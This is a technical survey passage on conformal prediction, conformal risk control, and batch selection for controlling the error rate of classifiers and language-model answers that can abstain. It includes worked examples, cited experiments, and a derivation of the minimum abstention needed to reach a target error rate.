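The binomial limits of the previous section hold with a chosen probability, which requires a wide margin. For example, 30 errors in 600 answers is an observed error rate of 5%, but the upper limit is 6.3%. Conformal methods need a margin of only about one error because their guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. However, most of them bound the joint error, and a system that seldom answers can have a low joint error and a high selective error.

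### The rank of a new case

Split conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single answer. It uses a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a label fits a case. A common choice is one minus the classifier's probability for the label. Each case has a separate nonconformity score for every possible label, unlike the scores discussed so far, which belong to the case as a whole.

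Suppose an engineer computes the nonconformity score of the right label for each of 99 calibration cases, and then a new case arrives with an unknown label. If the 100 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the score of the new case's right label is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has exactly a 95% probability of being no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score. The system forms a prediction set of every label that scores at or below that value, so the set contains the right label with probability 95%.

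For n calibration cases, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. Set coverage, the chance that the set contains the true label, is then at least 1−α. Without ties, it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1). With α = 5% and fewer than 19 calibration cases, k is larger than n, so the set has to include every label. The coverage guarantee holds regardless of the classifier's quality, but a poor classifier produces large sets.

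### Answering only when one label is left

A system can use prediction sets to decide when to abstain, answering only when the set contains exactly one label. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) studies this rule, which is more useful when more sets contain a single label. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets to make single labels more common, on the grounds that a person may have to resolve a set of two or more.

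When the system answers wrongly, its set contains a single wrong label and so misses the true one. Sets miss the true label in at most a fraction α of cases, so the joint error is at most α. The selective error can therefore be as high as α divided by the fraction of sets with one label.

For a verifier with only two labels, the error rate among answered cases is often close to this upper limit. A set that contains both labels always includes the correct one, so if no sets are empty, every miss falls on a case that the system answers. Suppose a fact-checker with α = 5% returns both verdicts for 600 of 1,000 claims and a single verdict for the other 400. The 50 or so misses are all among those 400, so about 12.5% of its answers are wrong.

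Empty sets lower the selective error, because each one counts as one of the permitted misses. With two labels, the selective error is the miss rate minus the share of empty sets, all divided by the share of one-label sets. *Classification with Reject Option* considers the exact rate of little practical use because nobody knows the true shares. But an engineer could estimate them from unlabelled cases, since counting the labels in a set does not require knowing the right one.

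Empty sets also cause needless abstention when α is higher than the classifier's base error rate. If the classifier's top label is wrong 3% of the time and α is 10%, the sets miss the true label about 10% of the time, so at least about 7% of them must be empty. The system declines those cases even though answering everything would have met the target. It can avoid this by giving the top label whenever the set is empty. An empty set already counts as a miss, so a wrong answer there can't raise the joint error above α.

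### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control drops the sets and works with a threshold and a loss for each case. The loss must lie between 0 and some maximum B, and it must never rise as the threshold rises. Joint error qualifies, with a loss of 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. If R̂ is the average loss over n calibration cases, the rule takes the lowest threshold at which

(n·R̂ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

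The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. With 99 calibration cases, α = 5% and B = 1, the rule allows four confident errors (cases that the system answers wrongly), because the number of errors plus one must be at most five. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the rule gives exactly split conformal prediction if the loss is 1 whenever a set misses the truth.

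The proof compares the engineer's threshold with one she could choose only if she knew more:

1. Suppose she also knew the new case's label. She could then find the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n+1 cases is at most α. Call this the ideal threshold.
2. The actual rule assumes the worst about the new case and charges it the full loss B. A threshold that passes with this charge also passes with the true loss, so the actual threshold is at least as high as the ideal one.
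3. The loss never rises with the threshold, so the new case's loss at the actual threshold is no greater than at the ideal one.
4. The ideal threshold treats all n+1 cases alike. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss there equals the expected average, which is at most α.

The conformal rule allows four errors in 99 cases, which is more than a high-probability guarantee would allow. With δ = 10%, a Clopper–Pearson limit on the joint error would allow only one error, and four would give a limit of 7.9%. As a result, if the base error rate is above 5% and the scores have no ties, the conformal threshold has a true joint error above 5% in about 44% of calibration draws. Lower error rates in the other draws bring the average down to 5%.

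As with one-label sets, the guarantee does not control the selective error, the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% coverage and a joint error of at most 5%, the selective error can be as high as 25%.

Assuming that the new case incurs the full loss B can make the threshold more cautious than the guarantee requires, mainly when losses are partial. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) calculate this slack and use it to set a less cautious threshold with the same guarantee. They tested the method on CIFAR-100, which contains small images in 100 categories, with a classifier that may name a broader group when it is unsure. With 50 calibration images and a target loss of 15%, the average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average prediction shrank from 10.77 categories to 8.92.

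### Why selective error breaks the proof

As in the fact-checker example, raising the threshold can increase the selective error by discarding correct answers. Suppose a verifier ranks its cases from most to least confident, and the target selective error is 8%.

| Cases answered | Errors among them | Selective error | Errors minus 8% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 1 | 10% | +0.2 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 5% | −0.6 |
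| Top 30 | 3 | 10% | +0.6 |

Raising the threshold from the top 20 to the top 10 doubles the selective error. Step 3 of the proof holds only if a higher threshold is at least as safe as a lower one, so it fails here.

The last column shows a common attempt to fix the method. Every wrong answer adds 1−α to a running total, every right answer subtracts α, and an abstention adds nothing. The selective error is at most α exactly when the expected total is zero or less. The total is easier to calibrate than the ratio it replaces, but like the ratio it is not monotone, because discarding a right answer increases it.

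In theory, the error rate can be well above the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a case in which many settings have the same unsafe error rate and their errors are independent. For 100 settings with a true error of 10%, plus one that never errs, and a rule that allows four errors in 99, its formula gives a 92% chance that at least one unsafe setting passes by luck, and an expected error of 9.2% against a target of 5%.

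Neighbouring thresholds on a real score accept mostly the same cases, so the chance errors in their measured losses differ far less. But Aldirawi and colleagues give a bound for any list of m thresholds and any loss between 0 and 1, provided the cases are independent and the last threshold on the list is safe. With 100 thresholds, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. If the target is 5%, the allowed excess with 1,000 cases is larger than the target. They prove that, with n calibration cases, an excess of order √(log m / n) is unavoidable for the conformal rule in the worst case.

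### Repairs

Measuring how far a single case can move the threshold can give a better bound. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that leaving out one case barely changes the loss. A monotone loss makes the rule stable enough to need no correction, while other rules incur a penalty that depends on their instability. For selective classification, the penalty is at most 2·max(α, 1−α)·E[K]/(n+1), where K is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one case is removed. If the score ranks cases well, the error rate crosses the target cleanly and K is small.

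On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the estimated penalty was 0.6 percentage points. Tightening the target by that amount raised accuracy on the accepted images from just under 90% to slightly above it. However, the estimate comes from resampling the calibration set, and the paper does not prove that it is high enough.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that turning this into a limit on selective error requires dividing the penalty by coverage before adding it to the target, because the penalty applies to the running total. A penalty of 0.6 points becomes 3 points for a system that answers 20% of cases.

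They also show that the popular shortcut of taking the lowest threshold at which the total is −1 or below, with no allowance for instability, is not valid. In an artificial population with 25 calibration cases and a 20% target, the shortcut's selective error is 20.8%. The excess is small, but it was calculated exactly, so the shortcut cannot be proved valid in general.

Their method begins with a safe threshold, the anchor, which they certify on separate labelled data. Suppose the anchor answers 60% of cases with a selective error of 5%, and the target is 20%. Its reserve is then 0.6 × (20% − 5%) = 9% of cases, or about 90 of 999 calibration cases. Each extra wrong answer subtracts 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from that 90, so the threshold can move about 112 places further down the ranking even if every extra answer is wrong. The method looks for the lowest acceptable threshold within that range. If the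 anchor's certificate holds, which has probability at least 1−δ, the method gives a finite-sample bound on selective error averaged over the final calibration.

The experiments used question-answering tests with a target error rate of 20%. On CommonsenseQA, the largest Qwen2.5 model tested (32 billion parameters) answered 67.3% of questions at the anchor and 77.5% after the extension, with 7.8% of those answers wrong. But the model did not need to abstain to meet the target, since it got only 16% wrong when it answered nearly every question. Choosing the anchor for its coverage instead of its reserve raised the share answered to 99.97%. TriviaQA was a harder test because the model could not meet the target without abstaining. On that test, the extension raised coverage only from 37.2% to 39.0%, and a seven-billion-parameter model answered just 0.4% of questions.

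*Learn then Test*, described in the previous section, answered more questions than the extended anchor in 51 of 60 comparisons. With high probability, it also limits the error of the specific threshold the engineer will use. An engineer who needs a bound on selective error therefore has little reason so far to prefer the anchored method.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, try to avoid choosing a threshold that passes by chance by requiring every stricter threshold to pass as well. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set. As written, the rule accepts no answers when the target error rate α is below about 50%. The strictest threshold accepts one answer, which lowers the total by only α if it is correct, but the rule requires a margin of nearly 1−α. The experiments must therefore have used a different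 starting point.

At a 15% target, the reported average selective error was 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The systems answered 46.2% of the questions on CoQA and 58.7% on MedMCQA. With only 100 calibration cases, the test error exceeded the target in 26% of splits on CoQA and 20% on MedMCQA. It is hard to put much weight on these figures because two of the variants compared have required margins that differ by 0.15 of an error and should accept nearly the same answers, yet on CoQA one exceeds the target in 25.5% of splits and the other in 65%.

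*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) keeps the conformal proof but changes what the threshold controls. It uses a selection rule to choose which cases to accept and a separate threshold to set how many labels to return for each accepted case. The loss on accepted cases falls as the label sets grow, so it is monotone again.

Selection can destroy exchangeability. If the engineer sets the gate from the calibration cases alone, those cases influence the gate but the new case does not. The exact version of the method therefore sets the gate from the scores of all n+1 cases, including the new one, so that a chosen share passes. This needs no label for the new case. The accepted cases remain exchangeable, so conformal risk control applies to them directly and bounds the expected loss given acceptance. The simpler methods lack this selective guarantee, but the exact version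 has to recompute the gate for every new case. The calibration-only version reuses one gate and has a high-probability guarantee instead. On two public data sets, Xu and colleagues found that the two versions performed nearly identically, though the calibration-only version was slightly more cautious.

The exact version can exceed its target error rate because the printed rule rounds (m+1)α up before subtracting one, where m is the number of accepted calibration cases. With 100 accepted cases and a 5% target, it allows five errors, and the expected loss can reach 6/101, or 5.9%. Rounding down gives the correct limit of four errors. The full algorithm also tries many gates and uses the calibration labels to choose the one that needs the smallest prediction sets. The theorem does not cover this search. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026)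 addresses this kind of search and bounds the selective error and the acceptance rate together.

The second threshold does not help a verifier that must give a single verdict, because the verifier has no prediction set to enlarge. It can instead use conformal risk control for joint error or the binomial methods for selective error.

### Agreement among a language model's answers

Researchers who apply conformal risk control to language models have mostly chosen to control joint error. An early example is *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), which used Google's Gemini Pro. The model generates several answers to a question and then judges which agree. Each answer's score is the number of other answers that match it. The system returns the answer with the most matches, or abstains if that answer has too few.

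The method scores answers by their agreement with each other rather than by the probability of the text, because that probability depends heavily on the length of the answer. Comparing every pair of answers takes many calls to the model. A version that needs fewer calls asks the model in one prompt how many of the other answers match. Neither version can detect an error that the model repeats every time.

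The error rate stayed within the bound in their experiments. On Temporal Sequences, a reasoning test with long answers, the method abstained much less than gates based on text probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two approaches performed about equally well. Both results depend on how the researchers judged whether an answer was correct. For TriviaQA they measured how many words of the reference answer appeared in the response, and for Temporal Sequences they asked a language model to rate the similarity from 1 to 10.

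Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tried to turn the average guarantee into a high-probability one. An error rate can't be negative, so if its average is at most 5%, it can reach 50% in at most one calibration draw in ten, which is a very weak guarantee. Splitting the calibration set into three parts, calibrating on each and keeping the strictest threshold lowers the 50% to 13.6%. They point out that bounds designed to hold with high probability are tighter still.

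*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to chains of reasoning. A model writes 16 solutions to a problem, and the system takes a vote over their final answers. A plain majority goes wrong when most solutions share a mistake, so the system weights each vote by the solution's quality. The weight can come from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), a language model acting as judge, or the probability of the text. The winning answer's share of the weighted vote is the score, and conformal risk control sets the threshold from 200 labelled problems. At a 10% target, this allows 19 confident errors among the 200.

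The table shows results with the reward model, averaged over 20 splits. GSM8K contains school math problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MATH-Hard is the hardest part of MATH.

| Problems and model | Error with no abstention | Target for joint error | Coverage | Joint error | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 46.6% | 10% | 55% | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| | | 5% | 45% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
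| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 28.0% | 10% | 75% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| | | 5% | 63% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 12.6% | 10% | 95% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| | | 5% | 80% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 13.2% | 10% | 96% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| | | 5% | 77% | 5.0% | 6.5% |

The joint error is close to its target throughout, and variation between splits can explain the 10.7%. The selective error depends on how hard the problems are, so with the same 10% target, one user sees 9.9% of answers wrong and another 16.8%.

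Only part of the improvement comes from the gate. For the GSM8K model in the table, a plain majority vote was right on 82.3% of problems and the weighted vote on 87.4%, before any abstention. Abstaining on fewer than 5% of problems then raised accuracy on the rest to 90.1%. Once the system can abstain, weighting mainly helps it answer more often, since the plain vote with its own calibrated threshold reached 89.6% accuracy but answered only 84% of problems.

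Gu and colleagues also derive the gain in accuracy from abstaining, which is p(1−p)Δ divided by coverage. Here p is the accuracy with no abstention, and Δ is the share of right answers that pass the gate minus the share of wrong ones that do. The fact-checker with 1,000 claims had p = 0.8, and its gate passed 71.25% of right verdicts and 15% of wrong ones at 60% coverage. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5625 / 0.6 = 0.15, which is the rise from 80% to 95%. If right and wrong answers pass equally often, Δ is zero and abstaining doesn't change accuracy. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, Δ was small for every score they tried, and so was the gain.

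### Dropping claims instead of whole answers

Conformal factuality abstains on parts of an answer, so one false claim among ten doesn't require withholding the nine true ones. It splits the text into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those at or below a threshold. Gu and colleagues attribute this filtering of unsupported claims to Mohri and Hashimoto (2024).

The threshold comes from the same ranking argument as split conformal prediction. Suppose a biography contains five claims with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and those at 0.70 and 0.30 are false. Claims at or below the threshold are removed, so a threshold of 0.70 or higher removes both false claims, along with the true claim at 0.60. The engineer finds the highest score of any false claim in each of 99 labelled answers, using zero if an answer has none, and takes the 90th smallest of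 these scores as the threshold. If a new answer is exchangeable with the labelled ones, it has at least a 90% chance of having all its false claims removed.

The guarantee limits the share of answers that contain any false claim, so an answer with one false claim counts the same as an answer with five. An answer that loses all its claims counts as a success, just as full abstention does. If the limit is 10% and the filter empties half of all answers, up to 20% of the rest may contain a false claim. Many readers would find it more natural to limit the share of kept claims that are false, but that is a selective error, so conformal risk control does not apply to it directly. It can limit the number of false claims kept as a share of all claims originally written, because that number never rises as the threshold increases.

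The basic filter's single threshold may be too lax for some topics, as it was for the fact-checker's medical claims. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) lets the threshold depend on the prompt, so that the guarantee can hold within chosen groups. It also lets the guaranteed probability vary between prompts, so that the filter can keep more claims on a hard prompt under a weaker guarantee, and it trains the confidence score so that the filter deletes fewer true claims.

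Reasoning poses a different problem because its claims depend on one another. If the filter deletes the second step of a proof and keeps the third, the third may be true but is no longer supported. Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) set a stricter requirement, which they call coherent factuality. Gu and colleagues describe the method as calibrating on the claims' dependency structure, so that the claims it keeps form a chain in which each step is justified.

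## How can a batch be screened so that few accepted outputs are wrong?

Conformal risk control has trouble with selective error because the number of accepted answers changes with the threshold. In a batch, the engineer can count how many outputs pass each threshold before releasing any, so she needs the calibration set only to estimate how many of those are likely to be wrong. Conformal selection uses this approach to bound the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong outputs among those accepted.

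Jin and Candès developed conformal selection in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) for shortlisting job applicants and drug candidates. One of their data sets has 41,127 molecules, of which about 3% are active against HIV. When they shortlisted the molecules whose conformal prediction set contained only the label "active", about 80% of the shortlist was inactive at 90% set coverage, and more than 35% was inactive at 99% coverage. Conformal selection with a 10% target picked 26.5 molecules on average from a test set of about 8,000, and 9.6% of them were inactive. It found only 8% of the active molecules, because the network could seldom distinguish them from inactive ones with that much confidence. With a 50% target, it found 41% of the active molecules.

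### A p-value for each output

The method treats each output as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output is wrong, so rejecting it means accepting the output. With n calibration cases, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few wrong cases have ever scored so well. The right calibration cases enter only through n.

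Suppose there are 99 calibration cases. A new output has a p-value of 4% or less only if at most three wrong calibration cases score at least as high. If the new output is also wrong, it is one of the four highest-scoring wrong cases among all 100. The 100 cases are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the new one, and the probability that the new output is wrong and has a p-value this low is at most 4%.

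This bound is weaker than the usual property of a p-value, which limits the probability of a low value given that the null hypothesis is true. If 20% of outputs are wrong, a wrong output gets a p-value of 5% or less about a quarter of the time. The bound still holds because it limits the probability that an output is both wrong and has a p-value that low, which is about a quarter of 20%, or 5%.

### Ten outputs, step by step

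The p-values go into a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. For a batch of m outputs and a target α, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with αk/m.
3. Find the largest k that passes, and accept the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

Take a batch of ten, a target of 10%, and 99 calibration cases, of which 20 are wrong.

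| Rank in batch | Wrong calibration cases scoring at least as high | p-value | Cutoff | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1% | 2% | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 4% | 3% | no |
| 4 | 3 | 4% | 4% | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 5% | 5% | yes |
| 6 | 4 | 5% | 6% | yes |
| 7 | 8 | 9% | 7% | no |
| 8 | 11 | 12% | 8% | no |
| 9 | 15 | 16% | 9% | no |
| 10 | 18 | 19% | 10% | no |

The largest passing rank is 6, so the procedure accepts the top six, including the third, which missed its own cutoff.

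Multiplying each p-value by the size of the batch explains the cutoffs. The sixth output's p-value is 5%, so in the batch of ten, about 0.5 wrong outputs should score at least this well. If six outputs are accepted, the estimated share that are wrong is 0.5/6, or 8.3%, which is within the 10% target. If seven are accepted, it is 0.9/7, or 12.9%. The procedure accepts the longest list whose estimated share of wrong outputs is at most 10%.

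An engineer could instead accept every output with a p-value of at most 10%, regardless of the rest of the batch. In this example, that rule would accept seven outputs. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) discusses selection by such a fixed cutoff alongside the Benjamini–Hochberg version. The fixed cutoff is another form of the conformal risk control rule from the previous section, so it bounds the joint error. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ends up with a cutoff of 6%, which is the target multiplied by the 60% of the batch that it accepts. This is the same relation between joint and selective error as before, with the accepted share of the batch as the coverage.

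### What the bound covers

Jin and Candès prove that the false discovery rate is at most α if each new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the rest of the batch, and no scores are tied. This rate is an average over both calibration sets and batches. The guarantee has no failure probability δ and needs no correction for searching over thresholds.

Conformal selection permits more calibration errors than a certificate does. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 calibration claims passed the gate, and a 5% certificate allowed at most 22 errors among those 600. If 60% of a new batch passes the same gate, conformal selection allows 29 errors among the same 600.

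However, the engineer has no guarantee for her particular calibration set. *Confidence on the Focal* points out that the p-values depend on one another because they all use the same calibration data. If that set contains too few high-scoring errors, every p-value in every batch is too low.

A certificate applies to a fixed threshold that the engineer can keep using, whereas conformal selection sets a new threshold for each batch. Whether an output is accepted therefore depends on the other outputs in its batch. If two outputs with very low scores replaced the top two in the table, the procedure would accept nothing, even though the scores of the outputs now ranked third to sixth would be unchanged. Those four would all be accepted if they were screened as a separate batch. However, an operator cannot validly drop the weak outputs first and then screen the rest, because a batch chosen by score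 is no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

Counting an empty selection as zero error matters most when the system is bad. Suppose every output is wrong. Then the selective error is 100% whenever the system accepts anything, and no method can lower it. The false discovery rate, however, equals the probability of accepting anything, so a system that accepts nothing in nine batches out of ten and only wrong outputs in the tenth meets a 10% target. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) cites this case as Benjamini and Hochberg's reason for preferring the false discovery rate, since it can still be controlled there. The case also gives people who read the accepted outputs a reason to ask how often the selection is empty.

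### Which calibration cases to count

Some versions of the method divide by the number of wrong calibration cases plus one, instead of n + 1. In the example, the denominator drops from 100 to 21, so the smallest p-value rises from 1% to 4.8% and the procedure accepts no outputs.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* why this version is so strict. Their system keeps only the model's labels that are judged reliable and leaves the rest of the data to people or stronger models. With p-values based on wrong cases alone, the procedure holds the false discovery rate below α times the base error rate. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, a 10% target effectively becomes 0.5%. They correct this by multiplying the target by (n+1)/(n₀+1), where n is the number of calibration cases and n₀ is the number of those that are wrong.

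The corrected method accepted 95.3% of the right answers, a share called its power, on the MATH-500 set of competition problems with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 5% target. The strongest alternative accepted 43.1%. But the correction exactly cancels the change of denominator. On the same scores, the corrected rule accepts the same outputs as the version Jin and Candès recommend for yes-or-no outcomes, so the 43.1% must come from some other rule or set-up. Their appendix already gives the ratio between the two kinds of p-value. The comparison shows how much a poor choice of p-value can reduce power, but not that the 2025 rule improves on the 2022 one.

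One advantage of the stricter version is that, as Jin and Candès show, its bound holds for any given pattern of right and wrong outputs in the batch. The bound would still hold for a batch with unusually many wrong answers, as long as wrong answers still scored the way they did in calibration.

### Conformal Alignment

Gui and colleagues applied conformal selection to language models. They call an output "aligned" if it meets a standard the user sets, such as agreement with a reference answer. Their method uses part of the labelled data to train a small model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts whether an output is aligned. This prediction is the score, and the remaining labelled cases are the calibration set.

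They tested it on TriviaQA and CoQA with two 13-billion-parameter models, OPT and LLaMA-2-chat. The predictor used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, along with several measures of how well 20 sampled answers agreed. The labelled sets had 100, 500 or 2,000 questions, with only 30% of each left for calibration. Each batch had 500 questions. Over 500 repetitions, the average error stayed at or below every target level from 5% to 95%.

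Power depended mostly on the language model. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, the method kept about half of LLaMA-2's right answers and almost none of OPT's. OPT was wrong on about half of the questions and LLaMA-2 on no more than a quarter. More labels helped only slightly, mainly at strict targets, and Gui and colleagues concluded that a few hundred were enough. (With too few calibration cases the procedure can select nothing, as a later section explains.)

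A comparison baseline accepted answers whenever the model's estimated probability of being right was at least 1−α. It missed the error targets and also kept fewer right answers, so the model's confidence estimates were both too high and poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

In the last test, a model wrote a report for each chest X-ray, and the method chose which reports could go to doctors unchecked. The error rate was again within the target, but power was lower than on the question-answering tasks. A report counted as aligned if an automatic labeller found that it matched the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings, so a report that missed two diseases could count as correct. The standard for TriviaQA was also loose, since an answer needed an overlap score of only 0.3 with the reference. The theorem bounds the share of accepted outputs that fail the chosen standard,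 and Gui and colleagues warn that the automatic labels for the X-rays can disagree with human judgement.

### Losses between right and wrong

A report with one minor omission and a report that misses a collapsed lung are both wrong under a yes-or-no test. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend conformal selection to losses anywhere between 0 and 1. Their framework, SCoRE, offers two kinds of bound:

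- The marginal deployment risk is the expected loss per case, where a withheld case counts as zero. For yes-or-no losses it is the joint error.
- The selective deployment risk is the expected average loss among the accepted outputs of a batch, and zero if there are none. For yes-or-no losses it is the false discovery rate.

Bai and Jin recommend the first when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, such as the money a laboratory can afford to waste on useless compounds. The first allows a system to accept a few very risky cases. The second suits a user who wants every accepted output to come from a low-risk group, however many are accepted.

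A p-value describes how likely an event is, which is awkward for a loss that can take any value. SCoRE uses e-values instead, which are defined by an average. An e-value E is a number, never negative, for which the expected value of the loss times E is at most 1. A large E is therefore evidence that the loss is small. The construction again relies on exchangeability:

1. Choose a threshold by a rule that treats the n calibration cases and the new output alike.
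2. Add up the losses of all n+1 cases, counting only those that pass the threshold. By symmetry, the new output's expected share of this total is at most 1/(n+1).
3. If the new output passes, set E to n+1 divided by the total. Otherwise set it to zero. The loss times E is then n+1 times the new output's share, so its average is at most 1.
4. The new output's loss is unknown, so compute E for every possible loss between 0 and 1 and keep the smallest.

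For the marginal bound, the system accepts an output when E is at least 1/α. An accepted output's loss is then at most α times the product of its loss and E, and the average of this upper limit is at most α. Bai and Jin show that this rule makes the same decisions as conformal risk control, so the new part is the selective bound.

A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values can screen the batch. It finds the largest k for which at least k of the m outputs have an e-value of m/(αk) or more, and accepts those outputs. With ten outputs and a 10% target, accepting six requires e-values of at least 16.7. Because of this threshold, each accepted output's loss, divided by k, is at most α/m times the product of its loss and its e-value. For a valid e-value, that product has an expected value of at most 1, so summing over all m outputs shows that the expected average loss among accepted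 outputs is at most α. The bound holds however strongly the outputs depend on one another, provided each e-value is valid.

Step 4 uses a worst-case assumption, so the selective version can be too conservative. Bai and Jin recover some power by dividing the e-values by random numbers between 0 and 1, so that some outputs that narrowly missed the cutoff are accepted and the bound still holds. But two runs on the same batch can then accept different outputs.

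They tried SCoRE on three tasks, averaging over 100 random splits for the drug and X-ray tasks:

| Task | Loss | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing drug candidates | development cost if the compound is inactive, otherwise zero | 30% of 906 compounds |
| Predicting length of stay in intensive care | squared error | about 1,000 patients |
| Writing chest X-ray reports | weighted count of missed and invented findings | 100 reports |

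Both kinds of risk stayed close to their targets. In the X-ray task, this took only 100 calibration reports, although another 300 labelled reports were used to tune and train the scores.

In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and batches of 100, SCoRE accepted far more outputs than thresholds based on high-probability bounds. These were Hoeffding and Rademacher bounds that hold at all thresholds simultaneously. Such bounds are much looser than those obtained by testing thresholds in a fixed order, as the section on certificates showed, so the simulations don't show how SCoRE compares with the best certificates.

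### Is batch selection slow and too strict?

Wang and colleagues, who developed the COIN certificate for question answering, criticize Conformal Alignment for having to compare every new output with the whole calibration set, which they call highly time-consuming for large tasks. They also say its Benjamini–Hochberg step rejects many correct answers unnecessarily.

The first complaint is weak as a point about computing. A batch of 500 and a calibration set of 600 need 300,000 comparisons, which a laptop does in well under a second. Sampling 20 answers to each of the 500 questions takes far more computation, because it requires 10,000 runs of a language model. Gui and colleagues also show that the procedure is equivalent to a single score cutoff, which one can find by sorting the scores once. SCoRE's selective version is slower because its running time grows with the square of the batch size,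 so a batch of 100,000 outputs takes about ten billion steps.

Wang and colleagues' Qwen result on CommonsenseQA is evidence for the second complaint, since Conformal Alignment kept 49% of the right answers and COIN kept 85%. With the Vicuna model, Conformal Alignment kept 48%, 44 percentage points less than COIN's Hoeffding version. On TriviaQA, the gap reached 40 points.

However, these averages count any split above the target as zero. Conformal selection is designed to bring the average error close to the target, so its error will often exceed the target in a single split, perhaps half the time. A method that kept nearly every right answer would then score about 50%, which is close to both of Conformal Alignment's figures. The Qwen model's base error rate was also only slightly above the 15% target, so meeting the target should not require rejecting half of its right answers. The scoring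 rule may therefore explain most of the gap. A fair comparison of the two methods would need each split's power and error reported separately.

A more practical objection is that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs the whole batch before it can accept any output. A fact-checker that answers users one at a time has batches of one. In that case, the procedure accepts an output when its p-value is at most α, and the false discovery rate equals the joint error.

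## How much must a system abstain to reach a target error rate?

Certificates, conformal risk control and batch selection all select the most lenient threshold that keeps errors within a target. The share of cases the system can then answer depends first on its base error rate. If a model is wrong on 24% of cases and the user will accept errors in 10% of the answers given, the system has to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, regardless of how the engineer sets the threshold or how many labels she has.

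Kotte proves this in a few lines. Let μ be the base error rate, α the target and p the coverage. If the selective error is at most α, the wrong answers that pass the gate make up at most αp of all cases. The wrong answers that the gate withholds make up at most 1 − p, because the withheld cases cannot contain more errors than cases. Every error falls in one group or the other, so

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

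The abstention floor is the smallest number of cases a system must withhold to reach a target error rate, assuming it withholds only errors. If a model gets 240 of 1,000 cases wrong and the target is 10%, withholding 140 errors is not enough. The number of answers also falls, so 100 errors remain in 860 answers, or 11.6%. Withholding 156 errors leaves 84 in 844 answers, just under 10%.

A gate reaches the floor only if every answer it withholds is wrong, as all 156 are in this calculation. This is possible when the score ranks every wrong answer below every right one, but real scores also put some right answers near the bottom. If a share w of the withheld answers is wrong and the selective error is exactly α, the system withholds (μ − α)/(w − α) of its cases. With μ = 24% and α = 10%, that is 15.6% when every withheld answer is wrong, 35% when half are, and 70% when 30% are. A gate with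 an uninformative score withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate, so w equals μ and the formula gives 100%.

The fact-checker from the earlier example has a base error rate of 20%, so it must withhold at least 15.8% of its verdicts to reach a 5% target. It withholds 40% because only 170 of the 400 withheld verdicts are wrong.

### What adds to the floor

For a given score, Kotte writes the least possible abstention as the floor plus two gaps. One of them, the dispersion gap, exists only when errors can be partial rather than yes-or-no. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5, and the target is 0.25. The floor is 33%, but even with a perfect ranking the system has to withhold the worst half of the cases, because withholding a case with a loss of 0.6 helps less than withholding one with a loss of 1. The dispersion gap is the extra 17 percentage points.

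The ordering gap is the abstention caused by imperfect ranking. For the fact-checker it is about 24 points, assuming no other threshold reaches 5% with fewer abstentions. A better score can shrink this gap but not the floor, which a more accurate model lowers. A certificate adds more abstention because its upper limit on the error rate must also meet the target.

The minimum abstention rate is never higher than the base error rate. If a system gets 24% of its answers wrong and its confidence score ranks every wrong answer below every correct one, it could reach zero errors by withholding 24% of its answers, or a 10% error rate by withholding 15.6%. Strict targets therefore require a lot of abstention mainly because actual scores rank some wrong answers above correct ones.

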